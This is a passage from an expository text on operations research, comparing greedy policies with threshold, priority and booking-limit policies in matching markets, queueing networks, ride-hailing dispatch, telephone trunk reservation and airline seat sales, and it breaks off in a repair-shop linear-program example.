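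Regret is the expected reward that a policy gives up compared with a benchmark. In *Optimal regret for dynamic matching with static priorities*, Kerimov, Qian and colleagues (2026) compare a policy with a planner who makes no matches until time t, then chooses the best set of matches among everyone who has arrived. A policy that also waited until t would have no regret at that moment but a great deal just before it, so they measure the largest regret at any time up to t.

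Their policy uses the linear program once, to decide which matches to allow. Each type then has a fixed ranking of its allowed partners, and a newcomer matches with the highest-ranked type that is waiting. The planner needs to know only which queues are empty, not how long the others are. In the four-type example, each type has just one allowed partner, so the ranking is trivial. In a branching network, partners farther from the type in surplus rank first, since they have fewer alternatives.

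This policy's regret stays below a constant however long the market runs, provided that the linear program has a general position gap. It has one if, at some optimal corner solution, the number of matches in use plus the number of types in surplus equals the total number of types. The four-type example meets this condition, with two matches in use and two types in surplus. The gap, ε, is the smallest of these match rates and surpluses after scaling so that one participant arrives per step. In the example, the smallest is the surplus of 0.2, and dividing it by the total arrival rate of 4.4 gives an ε of 0.045.

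Regret is at most proportional to 1/ε, and no policy can improve on that scaling. The condition would fail if As arrived exactly as fast as Bs, because their surplus would be zero. Without the condition, regret can grow with the square root of time regardless of the policy. The loss per participant still shrinks toward zero, but more slowly.

Nobody in this model leaves voluntarily, so stocks can grow as large as the policy needs. He, Wei and Xu (2026), in *Longest-Queue Policies in Dynamic Matching with Abandonments*, let people leave and penalize both waiting and departures. Their policy forbids any match whose reward, adjusted for the penalties it avoids, is less than the total shadow price of the people it matches. It matches each newcomer with an allowed partner from the longest queue among types with a positive shadow price, and uses types in surplus only if no such partner is available.

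The benchmark is the best value in the linear program, which no policy can exceed on average. If all arrival rates grow by a factor of s while people's patience stays the same, the policy's shortfall as a share of that value is at most a constant divided by s. This is because only waiting people with a positive shadow price contribute to the shortfall, and their expected number stays bounded while the total reward grows with s. This result requires the shadow prices to be unique and to stay the same when arrival rates change slightly. Without that condition, the bound is a constant divided by the square root of s.

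He and colleagues also simulated three markets at 20 sizes each. Their policy earned more than two alternatives that match only at scheduled reviews, at every size and review interval they tried. Longer intervals made the alternatives worse because more people left before the next review. This agrees with the result for kidney batches, although in these markets matches differ in value and the policy forbids some of them.

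The bound may be too loose to be useful in a small market with impatient participants, where the constant divided by s may be large. The four-type ban fails in such a market. In *Adaptive Approximation Schemes for Matching Queues*, AmaniHamedani, Aouad and Saberi (2025) point out that the low-regret results for markets without departures rely on participants being patient enough for a thick market to form. They compared fixed rules with rules that respond to queue length, in markets with one type of supplier and three types of customer. For the same number of matches, the best fixed rule cost 3.2% more on average across 1,000 random markets, and over 40% more in the worst. In one market built to show the effect, the difference was negligible when suppliers were very patient or very impatient but reached 208% in between.

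A weaker guarantee holds for markets of any size. *Dynamic Matching with Abandonment* proves that a suitable fixed priority list always earns at least half as much as a planner who knows every arrival and departure in advance. No policy without that foresight can guarantee more than half. The previous best guarantee was 19.2%. The list has to be well chosen, since a policy that makes every feasible match may use up scarce participants on frequent, low-value arrivals.

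When waiting is costly, the best rule for a given match may be to allow it only under some conditions, rather than always or never. Bušić and Meyn (2014), in *Approximate optimality with bounded regret in dynamic matching models*, study a market in which one unit of supply and one of demand arrive at each step and every queued unit costs money. The planner may do best to delay some matches until an imbalance between certain supplies and demands passes a threshold. Their threshold policy keeps the average cost within a constant of the lowest possible, even as the system approaches capacity and that lowest cost grows without limit. In the four-type market with impatient outer types, a planner with high waiting costs could likewise allow B–C matches only when both queues are long.

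## Queues in which a server should sometimes wait or serve another job

Because idle time can't be saved for later, a greedy queueing policy is non-idling, meaning that no server rests while there is work it could do. It also gives each server the job that brings the largest immediate gain. This policy is often optimal with a single server. With several servers, it can lengthen the line, or even make it grow forever at stations with spare capacity, because what one server does now affects how much work the others will have.

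### A slow server beside a fast one

Suppose two servers share one line of jobs. The fast server takes 1 minute per job on average and the slow one takes 10, both with exponentially distributed times. A job can't switch servers once it has started. The fast server is busy, the slow one is free, and five jobs are waiting.

Sending one of the five waiting jobs to the slow server raises the completion rate from 1 to 1.1 per minute, so a greedy policy does it. But even the last job in line would finish sooner, on average, by waiting for the fast server. It would take 6 minutes (1 for the job in service, 4 for the jobs ahead in line and 1 for its own service), compared with 10 on the slow server. Jobs closer to the front would lose even more by switching.

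The ninth job in line is the first that would take an average of 10 minutes whether it waited for the fast server or went to the slow one. If no more jobs are coming, the slow server should therefore rest unless at least nine are waiting. Kim, Ahn and Righter (2011) show in *Managing Queues with Heterogeneous Servers* that the threshold without arrivals is the ratio of the two speeds minus one, rounded up. A server half as fast as the other has a threshold of 1, so it should never rest while a job waits.

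If jobs keep arriving, the threshold is lower because a job that waits for the fast server also delays later jobs. The table shows the average number of jobs in the system under three policies, calculated by balancing the flows between states.

| Arrivals per minute | Never use the slow server | Use it whenever a job waits | Use it at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 0.99 (5 waiting) |
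| 0.7 | 2.33 | 2.40 | 2.08 (4 waiting) |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 5.22 | 5.01 (3 waiting) |

At 0.5 arrivals per minute, always using the slow server is worse than switching it off. By Little's law, the average time in the system rises from 2 minutes to 2.7, because some jobs spend 10 minutes with the slow server while the fast one is idle. At 0.9 arrivals per minute, the fast server can barely keep up and the slow server helps a lot, so the greedy policy comes within about 4% of the best threshold. Above 1 arrival per minute, the line would grow without limit if the slow server were switched off.

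Lin and Kumar (1984) proved in *Optimal control of a queueing system with two heterogeneous servers* that a threshold policy minimizes the average time jobs spend in the system. The fast server works whenever there is a job for it, and the slow one takes a job only once the line passes a set length. The theorem doesn't give this length, which depends on the arrival rate and both servers' speeds.

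Hyytiä (2014), in *Optimal routing of fixed size jobs to two parallel servers*, argues that when all jobs have the same size, if the best policy uses the slow server at some backlog, it also uses it at every longer one. Otherwise, at a longer backlog, the dispatcher would wait for the line to grow or shrink and then send a job to the slow server anyway. Because the jobs are identical, it would have been better to send one immediately.

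Hyytiä also shows how the threshold changes with the load. If the two servers take exactly 1 and 10 minutes and hardly any jobs arrive, a new job should go to an idle slow server only when the fast one has a backlog of more than 9 minutes. Each job then goes where it will finish soonest, and ignoring later arrivals does no harm because there are almost none. When one server is very much faster than the other, the threshold approaches the slow service time multiplied by one minus the load on the whole system. For a slow service time of 10 minutes, that is a backlog of 5 minutes at half load and 1 minute at 90%.

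Customers who chose a server for themselves would wait too long for the fast one. If they choose in order of arrival, each considers only the line ahead and, as in Naor's model, ignores the delay to those behind. With the speeds in the table, nobody would accept the slow server until nine were waiting, even at 0.9 arrivals per minute. Kim and colleagues build on an argument by Xu in which newcomers can go ahead of people already in the system. Everyone then has to take later arrivals into account, and with two servers their selfish choices produce the best threshold for the group. This approach doesn't work in general with more than two servers.

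The gap between the speeds usually has to be large before it helps to leave the slow server idle. Kim and colleagues also study call centers in which staff who don't take an incoming call make an outgoing one instead. At 90% load, the fast server must be eleven times as fast as the slow one before a waiting customer should pass up the slow server. Accounting for energy use can strengthen the case for a threshold. Li (2014), in *Optimal Control of a Heterogeneous Two Server System*, simulated a processor with two unequal cores and used a combined measure of delay and power use. The best threshold lowered that measure by up to 29.19% compared with serving jobs first come, first served.

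A different objective can also change the form of the best policy. Kim and colleagues cite a result by Stockbridge for a waiting room of limited size, where the manager minimizes the average wait of the jobs served. When the room is nearly full, leaving the slow server idle may be better, because jobs that arrive to a full room don't count toward the average. This is optimal for the stated objective, but few managers would want to shorten the average wait by turning jobs away.

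### More than two servers

Researchers long expected thresholds to remain optimal with more servers, but found this hard to prove. One reason, shown in an example by Weber, is that a single waiting job may do best to pass up a free server but accept the same server later, because the state of an even slower server has changed. In *On the Incomplete Results for the Multi-Server Slow Server Problem*, de Véricourt and Zhou (2005) found gaps in two published proofs. In *The slow-server problem with multiple slow servers*, Koole (2022) reported that numerical experiments supported the conjecture but that it had been open for nearly 40 years.

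Wang, Ameen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Optimality of a Threshold Policy for a Queueing System* that a threshold policy is optimal for one fast server and two identical slow ones. When both slow servers are free, the dispatcher uses one once the line reaches a lower threshold and both once it reaches an upper threshold. If jobs take an average of 1, 10 and 10 minutes on the three servers and no more jobs arrive, Kim and colleagues' formula gives thresholds of 9 and 10 waiting jobs.

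The proof starts from a value function of zero and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly, showing that each step preserves certain inequalities. One inequality ensures that the gain from sending a job to a slow server never falls as the line grows, which makes a threshold optimal. Another, new to this proof, ensures that the second slow server never adds more value than the first. Without it, using two slow servers might be better than using none while using only one was worse, and the thresholds could come in the wrong order. The main ideas came from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which proposed the new inequality in its first answer after about 20 minutes. Wang and colleagues corrected and rewrote the proof, and checked three key lemmas by computer. The general case remains open.

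### Serving the jobs that are about to leave

When two servers share one line, a non-idling policy can at worst make waits longer than necessary, but it can do far more harm when jobs visit several stations in turn. The standard example is the Rybko–Stolyar network of 1992, which *From Local to Global Stability in Stochastic Processing Networks* (2012) uses to explain its method.

The two stations, West and East, have one server each. Eastbound jobs are served at West and then at East, and westbound jobs in the reverse order. One job of each kind arrives per minute on average. A job needs 0.1 minutes of service at its first station and 0.6 at its second, so each station receives 0.7 minutes of work per minute, which is a load of 0.7.

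Completing a last-stage job removes it from the network, while completing a first-stage job only moves it to the other station. A greedy policy that maximizes immediate departures therefore always serves last-stage jobs first, interrupting a first-stage job if necessary. Neither server is idle while there is a job at its station.

Now suppose 100 eastbound jobs are waiting at West and the rest of the network is empty. If we ignore random variation, the following happens:

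- West passes jobs on at a rate of ten per minute, much faster than East can finish them. After about 11 minutes the line at West is gone and about 93 jobs are waiting at East.
- East works only on these eastbound jobs, because they are about to leave. One new westbound job arrives at East every minute and gets no service.
- No westbound jobs reach West, which therefore has nothing to do except the short first stage of each new eastbound job.
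- After 150 minutes, East has finished 250 eastbound jobs, the original 100 and the 150 that arrived in the meantime. The eastbound lines are empty, but 150 westbound jobs are now waiting at East.

The same sequence then runs in the other direction, taking 225 minutes and leaving 225 eastbound jobs waiting at West. Each round multiplies the backlog by 1.5. In the first round, West worked for only 25 of the 150 minutes, and it can't make up the other 125 later. The growth doesn't depend on starting with a backlog of 100, because random bunching of arrivals will eventually produce one that is large enough.

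The average loads do not reveal this. While East serves a last-stage job, no westbound job can finish its first stage, so no new last-stage work reaches West. Likewise, while West serves a last-stage job, no new last-stage work reaches East. Once either last-stage line has emptied, the two last stages are never served at the same time, and together they need 1.2 minutes of work per minute. In *A Hierarchical Approach to Robust Stability of Multiclass Queueing Networks*, Zhao, Gurvich and Hasenbein (2023) explain that such a group of jobs forms a virtual station, because only one job in the group can be served at a time. If last stages took 0.45 minutes, the virtual station would have a load of 0.9, and each round would shrink the backlog by about 18%.

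The simplest fix is to reverse the priority so that first-stage jobs go first. They take only 10% of each server's time, which leaves 90% for last-stage jobs, which need 60%. Each server delays some departures to keep the other supplied with work. Maximum-pressure rules, which take into account the queues before and after each step, also keep the network stable.

A manager would probably abandon the greedy priority long before the line reached thousands, but might first blame a lack of capacity. Speeding up the first stages wouldn't help, because the virtual station contains only last stages. The network is still used to test new methods. *Dynamic Control of a Make-to-Order Manufacturing System under Throughput Time Constraints* (2026) uses a version with each server at 95% load, where a fixed priority makes the lines grow without limit.

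### Other networks that become unstable

The Lu–Kumar network has the same weakness with only one kind of job. As LINE Solver's *Lu-Kumar Unstable Re-entrant Line Example* describes, each job visits station 1, then station 2 twice, and then station 1 again. If the four stages take 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.6 minutes, and one job arrives per minute, each station again has a load of 0.7. But if station 1 gives priority to the fourth stage and station 2 to the second, these two stages block each other's supply of jobs, and together they need 1.2 minutes of work per minute.

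This priority is greedy only at station 1, where fourth-stage jobs are about to leave the network. No job leaves the network from station 2, where the rule favors jobs with further to go. So a fixed priority need not be greedy to make a network unstable. Instability depends on whether work at one station cuts off the supply of jobs to another.

Other rules that seem harmless can also make a network unstable. *Instability of LIFO Queueing Networks* (Bramson, 2021) studies networks whose servers always take the newest job first. These networks are stable if every station has a load below 1 and arrivals from outside follow a Poisson process. But when Bramson adds two stations to the Rybko–Stolyar layout and has jobs arrive in tight clusters separated by long gaps, the number of jobs grows to infinity even though every load is still below 1. Even serving jobs in order of arrival can be unstable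 if a station's average service time differs between kinds of job.

Computer networks provide an even stronger result about favoring jobs that are about to leave. When several packets compete for a link, a router can send the one closest to its destination. *New Stability Results for Adversarial Queuing*, which studies worst-case arrival patterns, reviews proofs that this rule is unstable on certain networks even when packets enter at an arbitrarily low rate. Sending the packet furthest from its destination is stable on every network as long as no link receives more than it can carry.

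Many systems don't carry this risk. Zhao and colleagues note that every non-idling policy is stable at a single station with a load below 1, and also in feedforward networks, where jobs only move forward through the stations. The danger comes from loops, as when West feeds East and East feeds West. *Instability in Stochastic and Fluid Queueing Networks* (Gamarnik and Hasenbein, 2018) gives an exact test for networks with two stations, based partly on virtual stations. A network passes exactly when every non-idling policy lets jobs leave as fast as they arrive in the long run. No complete test exists for larger networks.

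### When greedy priority is optimal

When there is only one server, the order of service can't leave another server idle. Suppose jobs belong to several classes, each with its own values of c and μ. A job costs c for every minute it spends in the system, and the server completes an average of μ jobs of that class per minute. The cμ rule serves the class with the highest product of c and μ. That product is the rate at which serving the class reduces the cost per minute right now, so the rule is greedy.

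To see why the rule works, suppose an urgent job costs 4 per minute of delay and takes 10 minutes to serve, while a routine job costs 1 per minute and takes 2. Multiplying cost per minute by service rate gives 0.4 for the urgent job and 0.5 for the routine one. Serving the routine job first delays the urgent one by 2 minutes, which costs 8. Serving the urgent job first delays the routine one by 10 minutes, which costs 10. So the routine job should go first, although its cost per minute is only a quarter as high. The same comparison gives the better order for any two neighbors in line, so swapping neighbors until none are out of order gives the best sequence.

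The argument depends on the total amount of work being the same in any order. A server that never idles then becomes free at the same time whatever the order, and there is the same amount of work ahead of the next arrivals. As with Bellman's ratio for the gold mines, a rule that uses only present quantities accounts for everything that matters later.

Real services can violate this condition. *Multiclass Queue Scheduling Under Slowdown* (2025) cites evidence that patients who wait longer to move from acute care to rehabilitation can then need a longer stay there, and that the delay affects some types of patient more than others. The order of service then changes the amount of work, an effect that an index based on current cost and speed leaves out. The rule can also fail when jobs pass through several stations in sequence. Koole cites a counterexample for the second of two stations.

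### A dedicated server and a flexible one

Even without loops or slowdowns, the cμ rule can fail when two servers share some of the work. In the N-model, a dedicated server handles only one class of jobs, and a flexible server handles that class and another.

Suppose the dedicated server takes only urgent jobs and needs 1 minute for each. The flexible server needs 2 minutes for an urgent job and 1 minute for a routine one. Urgent jobs arrive at 1.2 per minute and routine jobs at 0.4 per minute. The servers have enough capacity for this load. If the dedicated server handles one urgent job per minute, the flexible server spends 40% of its time on the remaining urgent jobs and 40% on routine ones.

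An urgent job costs 3 per minute in the system, and a routine job costs 1. For the flexible server, the products are 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for urgent jobs and 1 × 1 = 1 for routine ones. A greedy policy therefore assigns it to an urgent job whenever there is one that the dedicated server isn't serving. For simplicity, we assume that service times are exponential, that either server can interrupt a job, and that an urgent job moves to the dedicated server whenever that server is free.

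Under this policy, the flexible server spends about 69% of its time on urgent jobs. That leaves 31% for routine jobs, which need 40% of its time, so the routine line grows by about five jobs an hour for as long as the system runs. Meanwhile, the dedicated server is idle for a seventh of the time, and the flexible server takes urgent jobs that the dedicated server could soon have done in half the time.

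A threshold fixes this by letting the flexible server help with urgent jobs only when the number in the system, including any in service, reaches a set level. This keeps a small stock of urgent jobs for the dedicated server.

| Urgent jobs needed before the flexible server helps | Dedicated server idle | Flexible server's time left for routine jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (greedy) | 14% | 31% |
| 3 | 11% | 39% |
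| 4 | 8% | 44% |
| 6 | 5% | 50% |

Routine jobs need 40%, so a threshold of 3 is slightly too low and 4 is enough. A threshold of 6 gives the routine line a comfortable margin but raises the average number of urgent jobs from 4.3 to 6.5. Each urgent job costs 3 per minute, so this adds almost 7 to the running cost, while the routine jobs that pile up under the greedy policy add only about 5 in the first hour. A manager who compared the two policies over a single hour could easily prefer the greedy one, but after a day of greedy service more than 120 routine jobs would be waiting.

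Harrison (1998) analyzed such a system in *Heavy Traffic Analysis of a System with Parallel Servers* and proposed reviewing the lines at intervals and planning the work up to the next review. In *Dynamic Scheduling of a System with Two Parallel Servers in Heavy Traffic with Resource Pooling*, Bell and Williams (2001) proved that a suitable threshold policy comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible cost as the load approaches capacity. For a system with moderate load, a manager would still have to find the best threshold by calculation or simulation.

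The greedy policy fails here only because urgent jobs cost so much more per minute. If both classes cost 1 per minute, the products for the flexible server would be 0.5 for urgent jobs and 1 for routine ones, so a greedy policy would serve routine jobs first. Routine jobs would take 40% of the server's time and leave 60% for urgent jobs, which need 40%. Both lines would then remain stable without a threshold.

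## Refusing some requests: pickup limits and reserved capacity

A service with limited capacity can turn requests away as well as delay them. A greedy policy never turns one away while it has free capacity, because serving it earns something now. In ride-hailing, telephone networks and air travel, accepting every request can use up capacity that would soon have served more people, or people who would have paid more.

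### The wild goose chase

A ride-hailing trip occupies a driver from the moment the platform assigns it, so the drive to the rider uses working time too. The usual greedy policy immediately sends the nearest free driver to every request, however far away that driver is. When few drivers are free, the nearest one is often far away. The result is a cycle that economists call a wild goose chase, in which long pickups keep drivers busy for longer, leaving fewer of them free and making the next pickups longer still.

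Suppose a city has 200 drivers and an average ride lasts 15 minutes. With I idle drivers, the average pickup takes 30/√I minutes. The square root appears because drivers are spread over an area, so it takes four times as many of them to halve the distance to the nearest one. Each trip takes 15 + 30/√I minutes of a driver's time, and 200 − I drivers are busy. By Little's law, the city can therefore complete

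(200 − I) / (15 + 30/√I)

trips per minute.

| Idle drivers | Average pickup | Drivers on the way to a rider | Drivers carrying a rider | Trips per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 3 min | 19 | 90 | 6.0 |
| 49 | 4 min | 34 | 117 | 7.8 |
| 25 | 6 min | 50 | 125 | 8.3 |
| 9 | 10 min | 76 | 115 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 18 min | 107 | 90 | 6.0 |

The same 200 drivers can serve six requests a minute with either 3-minute or 18-minute pickups. Throughput peaks at 25 idle drivers, because having more leaves too many waiting for work and having fewer leaves too many driving across the city to reach a rider.

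Suppose that 10 requests a minute arrive during rush hour and that riders accept any pickup of up to 20 minutes. The greedy policy uses up the idle drivers until pickups take 20 minutes. About two drivers are then idle, and the city completes only 5.7 trips a minute. The platform could instead use a threshold policy, like the one for the slow server, and refuse requests whenever fewer than 25 drivers were free. It would then turn away one request in six but complete 8.3 trips a minute, almost 50% more, with 6-minute pickups.

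Under the greedy policy, the wild goose chase can continue after the rush ends. If demand falls back to six requests a minute, drivers still become free at only 5.7 a minute, so the number of idle drivers can't recover, even though the city served the same demand easily an hour earlier.

### What Uber's data show

*Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2025) analyzes this failure in a model where riders respond to prices and pickup times, and drivers decide whether to work based on what they can earn. Lower earnings during a wild goose chase lead some drivers to stop working, which makes the problem worse. Taxis hailed on the street avoid the problem because the rider is already next to the car when the trip begins.

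In the model, one more idle driver means one fewer at work but shortens every pickup. In the example above, with 3 idle drivers and 107 on their way to riders, the shorter pickups would free the equivalent of almost 20 drivers. With 91 idle and 19 on their way, they would free a tenth of a driver. Castillo and colleagues call the ratio of idle drivers to drivers on their way "slack". The two effects balance when slack equals the percentage by which pickups shorten when the number of idle drivers rises by 1%. That percentage is 0.5 in the example. In Manhattan, the researchers estimate it at between 0.25 and 0.5, depending on conditions.

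Their 2017 draft, *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, applies the test to Uber trips in Manhattan from December 2016 to February 2017, divided into half-hour periods. Among periods with similar numbers of drivers, completed trips fell once expected pickup times rose above about five minutes. The pattern was clearest when few drivers were working. Slack was below 0.5 in 11.4% of the periods and below 0.25 in 1.4%. As slack fell toward 0.5, pickup times rose sharply, and so did the share of uncompleted requests, mostly because riders canceled.

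Some of that relationship is mechanical, since having few idle drivers lengthens pickups in any model. The fall in completed trips at long pickup times is stronger evidence, though it is observational, not experimental. Uber was already using surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high relative to supply. The draft suggests that surge pricing took effect too late, because fares rose steeply only once slack was below about 0.3.

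Castillo and colleagues then fitted their model to the Manhattan data to estimate the effects of other prices. A price 30% below the best one reduced total welfare by 41%, while a price 30% above it reduced welfare by less than 4%. A platform that had to charge the same price at all times would therefore set it at the 92nd percentile of the prices it would charge if they could vary by hour. In this model, surge pricing mainly makes rides cheaper at quiet times.

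### Pickup limits compared with surge pricing

A platform can also prevent a wild goose chase by setting a maximum dispatch distance. This is a constrained policy because it forbids long pickups even when a driver is free and the rider is willing to wait. Uber already had such a limit at the time of the draft, but used it mainly to prevent extreme cases rather than to manage shortages.

In *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing*, Castillo and colleagues conclude that some changes to the matching algorithm can avoid the problem, but that surge pricing performs better. The draft explains that a tight distance limit makes riders wait without a match and without knowing for how long, whereas the app normally shows them an approaching car at once. A limit also turns riders away because of where they are, however badly they need the trip, while a higher fare turns away those who would pay least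 and attracts more drivers.

*Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) finds that riders at all income levels gain from surge pricing, even though willingness to pay depends partly on income. Measured as a share of gross revenue, riders gain 3.57%, drivers lose 0.98%, and the platform loses 0.50% in current profits. Drivers who work long hours lose the most. The net gain of about 2% is far smaller than the 41% loss from underpricing, probably because a platform without surge pricing can still avoid a collapse by charging a high uniform fare.

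The comparison between pricing and matching had three authors, one of whom worked at Uber, which had a commercial interest in surge pricing. The case against pickup limits also depends on how well the platform sets them. Li, Dimakis and Courcoubetis (2025), in *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms*, use a mean-field model, in which each driver responds to the average behavior of a very large number of others. Under nearest-driver dispatch without a limit, the same city can settle into a state with spare drivers or one with long pickups and lost customers. A fixed limit doesn't always rule out the bad state. They prove that only one steady state remains if the platform keeps adjusting the limit to the rate at which drivers become available. At each rate, the platform chooses the distance that minimizes the time drivers spend waiting and driving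 to pickups.

They also simulated a day in a square city 10 km across, with 200 drivers, 10 requests a minute and rides that average 20 minutes. Riders gave up if they waited too long for a match.

| Pickup limit | Requests served | Average pickup | Driver's average wait for a match | Rider's average total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 59.1% | 0.8 min | 13.9 min | 5.0 min |
| 1 km | 72.8% | 1.1 min | 7.0 min | 3.8 min |
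| 2 km | 82.6% | 1.7 min | 2.7 min | 3.4 min |
| 3 km | 86.8% | 2.3 min | 1.3 min | 3.7 min |
| 5 km | 85.7% | 3.2 min | 0.4 min | 4.6 min |
| Adjusted continuously | 87.0% | 2.4 min | 1.2 min | 3.7 min |

A limit that is too tight does much more harm here than one that is too loose. At 0.5 km, more than a quarter of riders lose a trip they would have had with a 3 km limit, and drivers wait almost 14 minutes between jobs. Raising the limit from 3 km to 5 km reduces the share of riders served by only about one percentage point. The adjustable limit is practically tied with the best fixed one, because results for neighboring fixed limits vary by more than 0.2 points with no consistent trend. The adjustable limit should have a greater advantage when demand changes during the day, but demand was constant in this simulation.

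Long pickups do little harm in this city partly because unmatched riders wait. During a shortage, a driver who becomes free can choose the nearest of many waiting riders, which shortens some pickups. For similar settings, Li and colleagues estimate that the bad steady state is only 5–10% less efficient than the good one. In theory the loss can be unlimited, but only if riders become extremely impatient. Li and colleagues leave a comparison with surge pricing to future work, so their results don't contradict the finding that pricing does better.

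### Gaps that no assignment rule can close

Pickups can also get longer because idle drivers are badly spread out, even if there are enough of them. *The increasing gap dynamics in a general spatial matching model* (Fielbaum, Cominetti and Correa, 2026) studies drivers on a circle. When a request appears at a random point, the nearest driver takes it and leaves, and a new driver appears at another random point. The number of idle drivers therefore stays constant, which rules out the feedback behind the wild goose chase.

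Suppose four drivers are evenly spaced around a circle, with gaps of a quarter of the circle. A rider is on average one-sixteenth of the circle from the nearest driver. When a driver leaves, two gaps merge into one that covers half the circle. If the new driver appears in the middle of another gap, the average distance rises by 37.5%. The next rider has a 50% chance of appearing in the big gap, in which case one of the drivers at its ends leaves and the gap grows again.

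In the long run, this process spreads drivers less evenly than random placement would. A better assignment rule helps only a little. Fielbaum and colleagues prove that on a circle divided into a finite number of points, an optimal rule always sends the nearest driver on one side of the rider or the other. If a rule skipped both of these neighbors for a driver farther away, the platform could send a neighbor now and save the farther driver for the trip that neighbor would have taken later. The total distance would be no greater, and sometimes smaller. So even under the best rule, a rider in a long gap always removes a driver from one of its ends.

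For three to seven drivers on a circle of eight points, distances were 2% to 9% longer under the greedy policy than under the optimal rule. With four drivers and a longest gap of half the circle, the expected longest gap after the next request was 52% of the circle under the optimal rule and 54% under the greedy policy. Random arrivals and departures, rather than the greedy policy, cause most of the loss here. In a larger simulated network, the gaps still grew when requests were collected for six minutes and assigned together.

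The increase in waiting time varies widely. In a simulated ring-shaped city, the average wait rose from 2.0 to 3.6 minutes as an initially even spread of drivers broke down. In a simulation based on Manhattan data, it rose from about 1 second to 16, and waits stayed short because there were so many cars. Both comparisons start from a nearly perfect spread that no real platform has.

Uneven gaps can also set off a wild goose chase. In a version of the circle where longer pickups kept drivers busy for longer, the greedy policy reduced 10 idle drivers to almost none. When a random driver departed instead, which breaks the link between long gaps and departures, about 10 remained idle. Starting with 15 drivers, the greedy policy left about four idle, so a collapse isn't inevitable. The model leaves out the most direct fix, moving idle drivers into the gaps, and methods such as Lyft's learned matching,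 which account for where drivers will be useful later.

### Reserved circuits in telephone networks

Telephone engineers faced a similar problem with calls that took detours. Suppose there are three towns, with 100 circuits between each pair. A direct call uses one circuit, so the network can carry 300 direct calls at once. If all the direct circuits are busy, a call can go through the third town, but it then uses two circuits. If every call took a detour, the network could carry only 150.

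A greedy policy accepts any call whenever circuits are free. In a busy network, each detour can force direct calls on two other lines to take detours too. The network can then get stuck with many detours and many lost calls, much as a city can get stuck with long pickups.

The remedy is trunk reservation. Each line accepts a detour only if more than a set number of circuits are free, which keeps the last few for direct calls. For example, suppose a line has 10 circuits, and 8 direct calls and 4 detours arrive at random during the length of an average call. Suppose also that call lengths are exponentially distributed and that the other line on each detour always has room. Each detour counts as half a call because it uses two lines.

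| Circuits kept for direct calls | Direct calls lost | Detours lost | Average calls carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 30% | 30% | 6.98 |
| 2 | 18% | 66% | 7.25 |
| 4 | 14% | 86% | 7.17 |
| 10 (no detours) | 12% | 100% | 7.03 |

Reserving two circuits is best, though the gain is only about 4%. The gain can be larger in a whole network, because direct calls that get through no longer need detours elsewhere.

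If only 4 direct calls arrive instead of 8, the greedy policy carries the most, at 5.27 calls. Keeping two circuits free lowers that to 5.19, while banning detours lowers it to 3.98. The small reserve loses about 1.5% of the traffic, and the complete ban loses about a quarter. This makes trunk reservation practical even when engineers can't predict the load accurately.

### Booking limits on flights

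Airlines hold seats back for a different reason. Discount and full-fare passengers take up the same space, but discount passengers tend to book first. An airline that accepts every booking may fill the plane before full-fare passengers try to book.

Littlewood's rule, which Ken Littlewood of the British airline BOAC proposed in 1972, tells the airline when to stop selling discount seats. With x seats left, it should sell another one at a discount only if

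discount fare ≥ full fare × probability that at least x full-fare passengers will come

The right-hand side is the shadow price of a seat, because the last of the x seats sells at the full fare only if at least x full-fare passengers want seats.

Suppose a plane has 100 seats, the discount fare is $160 and the full fare is $400. The airline should stop discount sales once the probability of filling the remaining seats at full fare exceeds 160/400, or 40%. If full-fare demand is normally distributed with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, that probability is about 38% with 33 seats left and 42% with 32 left. The airline should hold back 32 seats and sell at most 68 at a discount.

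If discount customers always fill the seats offered to them, this limit brings in about $21,650 on average. The greedy policy sells all 100 seats at a discount for $16,000. Holding back 20 seats brings in about $20,470 and holding back 45 about $20,680, so moderate errors in either direction cost little. Holding back 75 seats earns no more than the greedy policy, and an airline that refused all discount bookings would earn only $12,000.

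An airline that forecasts full-fare demand from its sales records can hold back too few seats. Some travelers who would have paid full fare buy a discount ticket if one is available. The airline then records fewer full-fare sales, forecasts lower demand and holds back fewer seats on the next flight. More of these travelers then find discount tickets, and the forecast falls again. If this cycle repeats often enough, the airline can end up close to the greedy policy, even though it applies Littlewood's rule correctly to its forecast every time.

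## Adding the value of the future to each step

Littlewood's rule handles one booking at a time, just like the greedy policy that sells every seat at a discount, yet it earns more. A step-by-step rule can therefore work well if each action's score includes the value of whatever the action uses up or makes possible.

### The corrected score

The correction follows from the Bellman equation. Let V(x) be the most an airline can expect to earn from later requests when it has x seats left. A customer now offers r for a seat. The airline can expect r + V(x − 1) in total if it accepts and V(x) if it refuses, so it should accept when

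r − [V(x) − V(x − 1)] ≥ 0

The term in brackets is the shadow price of the seat. For the owner with one unit and an offer of 5, the shadow price is 10q, so the score for selling is 5 − 10q, which is −1 at q = 0.6 and 1 at q = 0.4.

Talluri and van Ryzin (1998), in *An Analysis of Bid-Price Controls for Network Revenue Management*, prove that the same comparison is optimal for a network of flights, where one trip can use seats on several of them. The bracket then holds the value lost by giving up all those seats together. But the airline would need to know V for every combination of remaining seats, and 20 flights with 100 seats each have about 10^40 combinations. Many airlines and hotels instead set one price per flight or night, called a bid price, and add up the prices of everything a request would use:

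score = r − Σ pᵢaᵢ

Here aᵢ is the number of units of resource i that the request needs, and pᵢ is the price per unit. The airline accepts a request if it has the capacity and the score is not negative.

### Quotas and prices

Take a repair shop with 40 working hours a week, which has to answer each customer on the spot. It expects the following requests:

| Job | Pay | Hours | Requests per week | Score at $50 an hour |
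|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | $90 | 1 | 20 | $40 |
| Standard | $120 | 2 | 10 | $20 |
| Long | $200 | 8 | 5 | −$200 |

A greedy shop accepts every job until the week is full. If the long jobs come first, five of them take all 40 hours and bring in $1,000. The best plan solves a linear program:

maximize 90 x(quick) + 120 x(standard) + 200 x(long)

subject to x(quick) + 2 x(standard) + 8 x(long) ≤ 40, with each x no larger than the number of requests

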